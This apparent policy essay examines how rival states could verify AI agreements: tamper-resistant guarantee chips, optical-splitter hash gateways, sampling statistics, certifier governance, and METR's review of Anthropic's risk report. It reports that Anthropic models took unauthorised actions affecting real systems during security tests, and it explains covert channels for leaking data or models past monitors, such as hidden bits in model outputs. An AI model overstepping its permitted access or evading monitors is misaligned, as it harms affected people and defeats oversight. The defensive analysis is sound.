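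The device is meant to replace the trusted third party that rival states cannot find, so its design would have to be fully open source and its enclosure able to withstand tampering by governments. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect the work to take several years and early versions to be less secure.

### Who makes the guard

Publishing the plans does not show that the factory followed them, a problem Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They doubt that existing commercial security chips would be adequate, because companies design them for lower stakes and hurry to release them. Even an open design might contain a subtle weakness, and they cite Dual EC as a possible precedent. They would prefer experts from rival states to design the device together and justify each choice,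 a rule that would have required the NSA to justify its choice of Q in Dual EC.

If the states cannot work together that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost from 5 per cent of the AI chip's price to 10 per cent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. One answer is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them.

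Factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors from each major bloc on site, and machines that need an international body's permission to make any other chip. Finished devices would go to randomly chosen customers, so a saboteur could not direct a rigged batch to a particular data centre. Inspectors would also test about one device in 1,000 thoroughly. If a saboteur has rigged n devices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about

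1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

This is 63 per cent for 1,000 rigged devices but only 1 per cent for ten. Secretly training a large model would require many rigged devices, so sampling is a reasonable protection against it. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

Later research supports their caution. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects chip production well enough, and recommends several layers of checks. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to prove that two finished advanced chips are identical. A guarantee processor also has to keep up with a modern AI chip, which limits how simple it can be.

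### A data centre that both states guard

A and B could instead leave the AI chips alone and check samples of the chips' work in a jointly built data centre. The host would send the inspector hashes of its records as the work happened. Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the host would bring the matching data, code and model to the joint data centre. Computers there would repeat the work and report whether the host had described it correctly and kept to the rules.

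Harack and colleagues suggest putting the building in a neutral country. Both states would inspect and guard it, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to erase or destroy the computers if someone attacked the building to steal the secrets inside. The two states would rely less on the neutral country than Crypto AG's customers did on Switzerland, because neither would have to take the neutral country's word for anything.

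Both states would still have to trust the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test AI models confidentially.

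That test involved willing partners, and rival intelligence services would be much harder to keep out. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. They also mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high-level security certificate.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspector could provide and operate the computers, so it would trust their results. The host would control the room around them and everything that left it, so it would not need to trust the computers.

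### Hashes through glass

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, has extended this idea to a complete inspection system in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. It works as follows:

1. The host connects a group of AI machines to the outside world only through monitored optical cables.
2. A splitter on each cable copies the light, so the host's device and the inspector's device receive the same traffic.
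3. The inspector's device calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those out of the building.
4. Another splitter gives the host a copy of the outgoing hashes. The host calculates the hashes itself and compares them.
5. The host stores the original data with a list of what they are supposed to be. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the matching data.
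6. The data go into a sealed room in the host's data centre. There, the host's computer and the inspector's computer each check the data against the hash, repeat the AI work and look for breaches.
7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The fourth step protects the host from a spying device. Anyone who hashes the same data gets the same hash, so the inspector's device has only one correct hash to send. If it replaced part of a hash with stolen data, the comparison would fail. But the host might notice only after the data had left, so it would be safer to hold back each hash until the comparison was complete.

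The device might also send information through the timing or brightness of its light. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the signal to electricity and resends it as new light on its own schedule. The host could change the hashes in the process, so another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device.

The inspector has a similar worry about the host's traffic, because some fields in internet messages can hold almost any number and the host could use them to send hidden information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that overwrites these fields. Some fields need unpredictable values, because outsiders could otherwise hijack the connection, but neither side can be allowed to choose those values.

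The two sides therefore generate the values together. Suppose they need four bits, and the host picks 0110 and the inspector picks 1011. Each commits to its choice without revealing it, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. They then reveal the numbers and add them bit by bit, modulo 2, to get 1101. If at least one side chose at random, the result is random. Both can watch the gateway's output through splitters to check that it used the right values.

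Repeating a large model's work in the sealed room requires powerful AI chips that perhaps neither side fully trusts. The draft proposes keeping the host's original result in a small trusted computer and giving the powerful machine only the inputs. A rigged machine cannot copy a result it was not given, so it has to do the calculation.

### Why the shared parts are glass

The simplest optical splitter is just glass fibres fused together, with no transistors or software in which to hide a backdoor. Experts from both states can examine it under a microscope and, if still suspicious, replace it and take the original to a laboratory. By contrast, a chip with altered dopants might pass a much more thorough inspection.

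Other simple parts make a link one-way. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, and the receiving device can have a light sensor but no laser to reply with. The inspector can use such a link to send challenges into the sealed room without getting anything back through it.

Glass controls who sees the traffic, but chips still have to process it. Under the draft, each state can therefore supply the chips it relies on, and any chip made elsewhere counts as untrusted by that state. The United States and China could both make simple chips for this purpose. A state without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally's chips, which would bring back part of the problem. All parties would also depend on guards, cameras and inspectors to make sure nobody had added a cable or bypassed a splitter.

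### What 300 checks can show

The inspector cannot repeat all of a data centre's work and does not need to. Suppose a share p of the recorded work breaks the rules, and the inspector checks n records chosen at random. If every check recognises a breach when there is one, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The inspector wants to know how large p could be before a clean result became unlikely, say less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

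p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 checks without a failure, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the recorded work was in breach. With 10,000 checks the limit falls to 0.03 per cent. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so the inspector can check a much smaller share of the work at a large one.

The result is a share, though, and a small share can still be a lot of work. In the example in Cankaya's draft, 200,000 AI chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so one per cent is 170 million requests. If the agreement banned something that would be dangerous even once, 300 checks would be almost useless, because each request would have only about a one in 57 million chance of being selected. The rule is much better suited to an agreement about large-scale computing, where a violation would leave many records.

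### What a clean result can miss

The 3/n rule covers only traffic the inspector has recorded, so it gives no information about hidden data centres or work whose results never cross a monitored link. Readers of the draft raised the problem of hidden data centres, and Cankaya agreed it was important but left it outside the design. The inspector would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales and a comparison of each building's power use with its declared work.

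A correct re-run can also miss a breach. It may confirm that a certain model gave a certain answer, but deciding whether the answer helped someone plan a cyberattack requires judgement. The draft suggests using AI systems as inspectors. If they recognised only half of all breaches, the limit would double to 6/n, so 300 clean checks would rule out only breach rates above about 2 per cent. Calculating the limit reliably would require knowing how often the inspectors missed breaches. A simple rule, such as a list of approved models, would be much easier to check.

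Failed checks are hard to interpret too. A hash might not match because the host cheated, a memory chip flipped a bit or the inspector's software was wrong. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. AI inspectors would also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one record in 1,000, 10,000 daily checks would produce about ten false accusations a day. A host cheating on a small scale could blame the same kind of error.

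The draft proposes extensive testing beforehand to learn which errors are normal, followed by an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but it does not yet specify that procedure. One reader objected that politics could not fix this afterwards, because the rate of false alarms limits what any investigation can prove. The objection is largely right, although a second check by a different method could remove many false alarms before anyone made an accusation.

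The inspector's computer could also leak secrets by disagreeing on purpose, because the inspector would learn something just from seeing that a disagreement had occurred. Each disagreement would reveal very little, perhaps one bit, but the states would need to limit how many such faults they tolerated.

### Cost and training runs

Cankaya expects states and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. This estimate is encouraging, but it leaves out the cost of guarding and inspecting every data centre.

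Making AI computations exactly repeatable could be a larger burden. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. One reader of the draft argued that keeping every program repeatable would slow ordinary work and encourage companies to move it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running trained models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published repeatable software for its V4 model. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

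Training is harder to monitor because each step depends on the one before, and the machines exchange far more data. The monitored area might have to include the entire cluster. If one training run used several data centres, the states would also have to check the links between them. Cankaya suggests random sampling of those links, but would start by monitoring the use of trained models and auditing new models after training. This would leave a serious gap in an agreement that limits training, because an audit of a finished model comes too late to prevent a forbidden run and might not show how the host trained it.

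### Side channels and physical access

The design assumes that the monitored cables are the only way for data to leave. But computers also give off radio waves and disturb the power supply, and either could carry information. Cankaya expects some of these signals to get through, but aims to keep their capacity below a few thousand bits per second with filters, shielding and deliberate radio noise, so that the host could not secretly move a large model or the results of a major project.

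The sealed room needs stricter protection. The inspector's computers inside it work directly on the host's secrets, so even a few leaked bits might matter. But the room could be as small as three racks, which makes strong shielding and constant guarding more practical than for a whole data centre. It would also be inside the host's building, so the secret data would never have to leave the site.

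Hidden messages could also leave through the monitored cables, inside the AI model's answers. If the re-run check allows small rounding differences, the host has some freedom in what the model writes. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the host could in the worst case use this freedom to send about 40 million bits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway. Exact re-runs would close it, so the security of the design depends heavily on software that produces exactly repeatable results.

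Zero-knowledge proofs of the declared work might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary, because no inspector's computer would have to see the data. Using published results for a model with 13 billion parameters, Cankaya calculates that 100 AI chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, that would limit false declarations to about 0.03 per cent. Each proof for a model 100 times larger might need ten times as much computing. Current proof systems also work with whole numbers and do not easily reproduce the rounding in AI chips, so Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan.

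### What engineers have tested

Cankaya and colleagues tested the gateway as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They point out that other researchers have built gateways that clean traffic at that speed, though those designs relied on one trusted owner. When the paper appeared, nobody had combined the parts into a hardware version of the shared gateway, and the researchers called for specialists to attack the design.

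Work on exact re-runs has made more progress. Cankaya wrote software that reproduces the rounding of AI chips for a small language model, Qwen3 4B, but it is still a slow proof of concept. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way an inspector can check, and is studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest data-centre cables. The Oxford laboratory planned to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026, according to HAIGL's *hardware ai governance lab*.

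These tests support parts of the design but provide little evidence of how it would hold up against a hostile government. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install separate checking devices after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take years. The shorter estimate is plausible for the devices themselves, but testing them against skilled attackers and negotiating access to the buildings could take much longer.

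### Six ways to catch a violation

No single device would have to carry the whole agreement. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of checking. Their assessments of readiness are verbal, without dates or probabilities:

| Layer | Whom or what the inspector relies on | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Early versions exist, but attackers can probably break them |
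| Network taps | The taps, the computers that analyse the data and site security | Possible to add to existing chips, but the taps and the analysis need development |
| Power meters and other sensors | The sensors, the computers that analyse the data and site security | Possible to add to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees willing to report a violation | Ready to introduce, though their effectiveness is uncertain |
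| Interviews with staff | The inspector's ability to notice lies | Fairly simple and used before |
| National intelligence | The inspector's own agencies | Already in use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

The layers fail in different ways. A flaw in an AI chip's security features may be impossible to repair after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A faulty network tap would be much cheaper to replace. Whistleblowers do not depend on this hardware, but they need someone who will act on their reports, as Crypto AG's former head of research found when he went to the Swiss police.

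If six independent checks each missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. In practice more would escape, because the checks have some weaknesses in common. Taps and sensors, for instance, both depend on security at the site and on trustworthy computers to analyse the readings, so a state that could corrupt the guards might defeat both at once.

Each layer must also show that the host described its work truthfully, that the work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else and that no secret data centres exist. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating state would attack whichever of these the inspector checks least well. A and B could therefore begin with interviews, protected whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, and add taps and sensors as the technology improved. They would still need the human sources, because an employee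 or a spy might reveal a data centre that has no taps.

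## A certification scheme that does not rest on one certifier

Before States A and B installed a recorder in their data centres, they would have to agree on who may see its design, who may refuse it and who may change it later. Researchers have paid less attention to these questions than to the equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations but leaves open what powers an international body should have, how it should make decisions and how countries should share control of it.

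### Four ways to share the authority

| Model | Who sees the full design | Who can refuse the recorder | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral certifier | The vendor and the certifier | The certifier | The vendor, with the certifier's approval |
| Mutual recognition | The vendor and its home certifier | The home certifier, or the other state if it invokes an exception | The vendor, with its home certifier's approval |
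| Separate approval | Both states' certifiers | Either state | Both states, each with its own key |
| Joint body | Staff from both states, working together | Depends on the body's voting rule | The body |

A single neutral certifier is cheap and keeps the design away from the rival's engineers. But states A and B would learn only its verdict, and it would be as tempting a target for compromise as a neutral vendor.

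Mutual recognition suits states that already trust each other's laboratories, and in 2014 even Common Criteria members cut back what they had to accept from one another. If a company in A built the recorders, mutual recognition would require B to rely on A's certifier for a device that B suspects is designed to spy for A.

Separate approval lets each state rely on its own experts, but it doubles the work and allows either state to block the recorder. It also lets both states' intelligence services study the design for flaws, which they might keep to themselves.

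In a joint body, experts from A and B would run the tests in the same laboratory and see the same results, so either side would find it harder to hide a discovery. Decisions by majority vote would be a problem, because neither state is likely to accept a recorder that its own experts rejected, even if most of the body approved it.

The best scheme seems to be a combination in which a joint laboratory does the testing but each state's certifier makes its own decision. Both governments would then have the same evidence, and neither would depend on the other's judgement.

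### What three approvals are worth

Suppose A and B add a certifier from a third country and require all three to approve. The numbers below are assumptions, because nobody knows how often governments compromise certifiers. Each certifier has a 0.2 probability of being compromised, which means that it would knowingly approve a rigged recorder. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are compromised is

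0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now add a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause that defeats all three at once. For example, they might all use test equipment with chips from one corrupt supplier. The risk becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107, or 10.7%.

Certifiers also make honest mistakes. If each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound recorders, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or 14.3%.

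The same assumptions give these results for other rules:

| Approvals required | Risk that enough certifiers are compromised | Risk with a 10% shared cause | Sound recorders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 20% | 28% | 5% |
| Both of two | 4% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 19.4% | 0.7% |
| All of five | 0.03% | 10.0% | 22.6% |

When certifiers may share a cause of failure, going from three certifiers to five hardly reduces the risk but blocks many more sound recorders. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the risk far more, to 5.8 per cent with three certifiers. A and B should therefore spend money on different test equipment and software and separately trained staff before adding more certifiers.

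Failures often share a cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The same partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation.

The two-of-three rule almost eliminates wrongful refusals, but if the certifiers are independent, it makes approval of a rigged recorder 13 times as likely as when all three have a veto. The true risk may be lower because the model assumes that all compromised certifiers are allies. An official secretly working for A would approve A's backdoor, but one working for B would want to expose it. Two certifiers from rival states are therefore better than two from friendly ones.

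An honest certifier can also miss a backdoor. If each certifier has a 0.2 chance of being dishonest, and honest ones overlook a well-hidden backdoor half the time, each approves the recorder with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. All three then approve it about 22 per cent of the time, even without a shared cause. The 0.8 per cent is only the chance that all three are dishonest.

### When the certifiers disagree

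A government might also refuse a recorder it knows is sound, to delay inspections or win a concession elsewhere. If the data centre may run without a recorder during the dispute, the host government gains from the delay. If the data centre has to close, the inspecting government can shut down a rival's facility by objecting to a circuit board.

A and B could reduce both incentives by leaving the last approved recorder in place. For a first installation, they could rely on resident inspectors and power readings until they agreed. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. That rule would be too harsh for a certifier that has found a problem, but reasonable for a state that never sends its experts to the laboratory.

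A refusal should normally come with a test that the other certifiers can repeat. If they get a different result, a third laboratory could repeat the test, but its finding should be advisory and should not override the veto. Sometimes a state will have a good reason to refuse that it cannot explain without revealing an attack its intelligence service uses. The agreement could allow each side a few unexplained refusals, much as lawyers in some countries can reject a few jurors without giving a reason. The state that used one would pay for the replacement part.

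### Changing the recorder after approval

Both states would have to check every update against its source code and then sign it. A new function would also need a new evaluation, whereas a small repair might need only a few weeks' work.

A less obvious risk is that the host reinstalls an old version with a known flaw. Suppose version 3 has a flaw that lets the host hide traffic, and version 4 fixes it. Both states signed version 3 when they thought it was sound, so its signatures are still valid and the host could reinstall it. The recorder therefore needs a counter that only goes up and stops the recorder from running anything older than the latest approved version.

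Either state could also withhold its signature from an urgent repair so that it could keep exploiting the flaw. A deadline of, say, 14 days to sign or give reasons would help. If the deadline passed, the inspector could have the right to extra checks, such as more re-runs of recorded work or a visit to the building. The recorder should keep working, because otherwise a state could shut it down by withholding its signature.

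### Telling both states about a flaw

Both certifiers will find flaws, and each will be tempted to report the minor ones and hide those its own side could exploit. The agreement should require them to report each flaw to both states and the vendor at the same time, as the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment usually did. Other countries that use the same recorder should also learn of the flaw then, and the public should learn of it after it is repaired.

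A's and B's teams could examine the recorder separately and list what they find. Each team sends the other the hash of its list, and then they exchange the lists. Neither can add the other's discoveries to its own list without changing the hash.

The overlap between the lists also helps to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose A's team finds 20 flaws, B's finds 25, and ten are on both lists. B's team found half of A's flaws, so if it is equally good at finding all flaws, its 25 are about half of the total:

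20 × 25 / 10 = 50.

The teams have found 35 different flaws between them, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the flaws that are hard to find, which would include a good backdoor.

A team could still leave flaws off the list it exchanges. To discourage this, the third certifier could secretly add artificial flaws to the copies that the teams examine. Suppose a team finds ten artificial flaws and 20 real ones, and cannot tell them apart. If it withholds three at random, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one is artificial. The third certifier would then know that the team had either missed that flaw or concealed it. One omission proves little, but repeatedly omitting the most useful flaws would be hard to excuse.

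Disclosing a flaw also tells the host how to deceive the recorder before anyone has repaired it, which is another reason to allow extra inspections until the update is installed. Keeping it secret would be worse, because the inspector might go on trusting readings that the host already knew how to falsify.

### Destroying recorders to test them

Destructive sampling is expensive if a saboteur has altered only a few recorders. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten altered units among 1,000, A and B would need to destroy about 260, which they could hardly afford for every batch. Seals, guards and a second type of recorder would have to protect against the occasional altered device.

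The two states should choose the samples after delivery, using random numbers they generate together, so that the vendor cannot prepare the units that will be inspected. They should also take some recorders out of data centres, because the host may have had months to tamper with those. The host might insist on wiping such a recorder's memory before anyone dismantled it, which could erase altered software along with the secret readings. Keeping the program and the readings on separate memory chips would let the host wipe the readings without erasing the program.

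Anti-doping laboratories keep part of an athlete's sample sealed in case the first result is disputed. A and B could likewise set aside untested recorders from the same batch, which would settle arguments about a fault in the whole batch. If the dispute were about tampering with a single recorder, they would have to rely on photographs that both teams took as they cut it open.

### Who could do the work in late 2026

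Several public bodies have relevant skills, but each is backed by a government. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests both British and foreign companies' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked the company's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

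The institute disclosed the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day. Certifiers that disagreed about a recorder could publish their investigations the same way. The incident also shows that a skilled evaluator can cause harm with its own tests.

The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST, the agency that standardised Dual EC. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of AI chips to China, so Beijing would hardly regard CAISI as neutral. Washington would have the same objection to CnAISDA, a group of Chinese research organisations that presents itself as China's counterpart to these institutes. The government institutes' international network compares testing methods but does not issue certificates. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not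 China.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model and its source code, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and fine its provider. But the act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and China would have reason to distrust the Commission, which has proposed measures against Chinese suppliers.

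These institutes mostly test models, and certifying a recorder also requires people who can examine chips and circuits. A joint laboratory could recruit them from smart card laboratories and universities. It could also borrow the institutes' experts without asking either state to accept a foreign institute's verdict.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Private evaluators have recently had unusually deep access to an AI company. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Part of the report covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

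Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

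Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. A reader of the public risk report would have reached roughly the right conclusion about the danger, but too favourable a view of a safeguard against it. A public certificate for an AI recorder could mislead in the same way if it correctly stated that the recorder passed but left out that the evaluators had deceived it several times before finding a setting that worked.

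*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of another part of the risk report, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In the public version, the company said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

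The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers. States would have even stronger reasons for secrecy. Hiding some details from the public is reasonable as long as both states' certifiers can see them.

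METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A recorder's certificate should disclose at least that much and list the tests that the evaluators wanted to run but could not. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A and B should not allow the vendor or the host to cancel a check.

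### Money and staff

METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. One staff member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Critics consider such precautions inadequate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

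Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still withdraw the access. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

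A treaty could give the evaluators a legal right of access. A and B could pay equal shares into the laboratory's budget several years ahead, so that neither could punish an unwelcome finding by cutting funding. The vendor should not choose or pay the evaluators, and laboratory staff should have to wait a few years before taking a job with the vendor. Each state would select its own experts. A could reject a limited number of B's experts on suspicion of spying. Without the limit, A could keep out everyone competent.

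### AI models as evaluators

AI models can now search a recorder's code for flaws far more cheaply than human experts. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws, more than three-quarters of those the organisers had planted in open-source software, and 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved greatly since then. But the planted flaws resembled ordinary programming errors, and a backdoor like the one in Dual EC would be much harder to find.

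If a model reports a flaw, other people can usually check the report by reproducing the attack, so B can use a discovery by an American model without trusting its maker. A report that finds no flaws can't be checked this way, so its value depends entirely on the model. The model's maker, or a government pressuring it, could have trained the model to miss a particular weakness, and the other state might be unable to detect this by testing the model.

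Anthropic's investigation of its four security incidents shows how dependent evaluators can become on one maker's model. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 records of Claude's work but missed some relevant ones. Staff found the missed records, which included the fourth incident, while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found no further incidents of similar severity.

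There is no sign that Claude concealed anything, and people could not have read so many records. But Anthropic made both the reviewer and the model under review. Its risk report also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

A and B could each use models from their own companies on isolated computers and then compare results. Their results would not be fully independent if the models had learned from the same data, or if one company had trained its model on the other's answers. The host could use the same models to look for ways around the recorder, so the certifiers should examine the recorder again whenever much stronger models appear, instead of letting a certificate run for five years.

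A machine-checked proof requires much less trust in whoever produced it. The engineers write a precise statement about a program, such as "the recorder sends out nothing except the agreed hashes", and a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. A and B could each write their own checker, so it would not matter if an untrusted AI model had written the proof.

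Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. In 2009, Australian researchers finished one for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the development of their tools. AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, which makes it much more realistic to prove all of a recorder's software correct, and to do it again after each update.

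The weak point is the formal statement of the states' requirements. If a model translated the requirements into formal language, it could leave out the timing of the messages, which a spy might use to send secrets. The recorder could still leak even if the proof was correct. Experts from both states would have to read the statement themselves, but it should be much shorter than the program. They would also need to inspect the hardware, because the original seL4 proof assumed that the chip and the compiler worked correctly.

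### Would rival states share the design?

Many officials would object that no government would show a rival the plans for a device that guards its AI data centres. They could argue that the plans would help the host cheat and help the inspector's spies break in.

A recorder's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The private keys and the host's data have to stay secret, but the circuit plans can be published, as Britain and Norway did with the plans of their warhead detector. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software. With confidential computing, both sides can inspect every byte of a program while the data it processes stay private.

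The states can also keep some of their tests secret. Harack points out that a host could prepare for tests it knew in detail, and that some test questions, such as those about biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves. A and B could therefore agree on the recorder's design without telling each other which attacks they would try on it.

The objection is stronger for advanced AI chips, whose designs are among their makers' most valuable secrets, but a separate recorder built with simple chips would not reveal them. If A and B still would not share the recorder's design, each could build its own, connect it to the same cable and compare results with the other. Each host would then have to isolate a device it was not allowed to open, which is possible but would require much more trust in the shielding and the guards.
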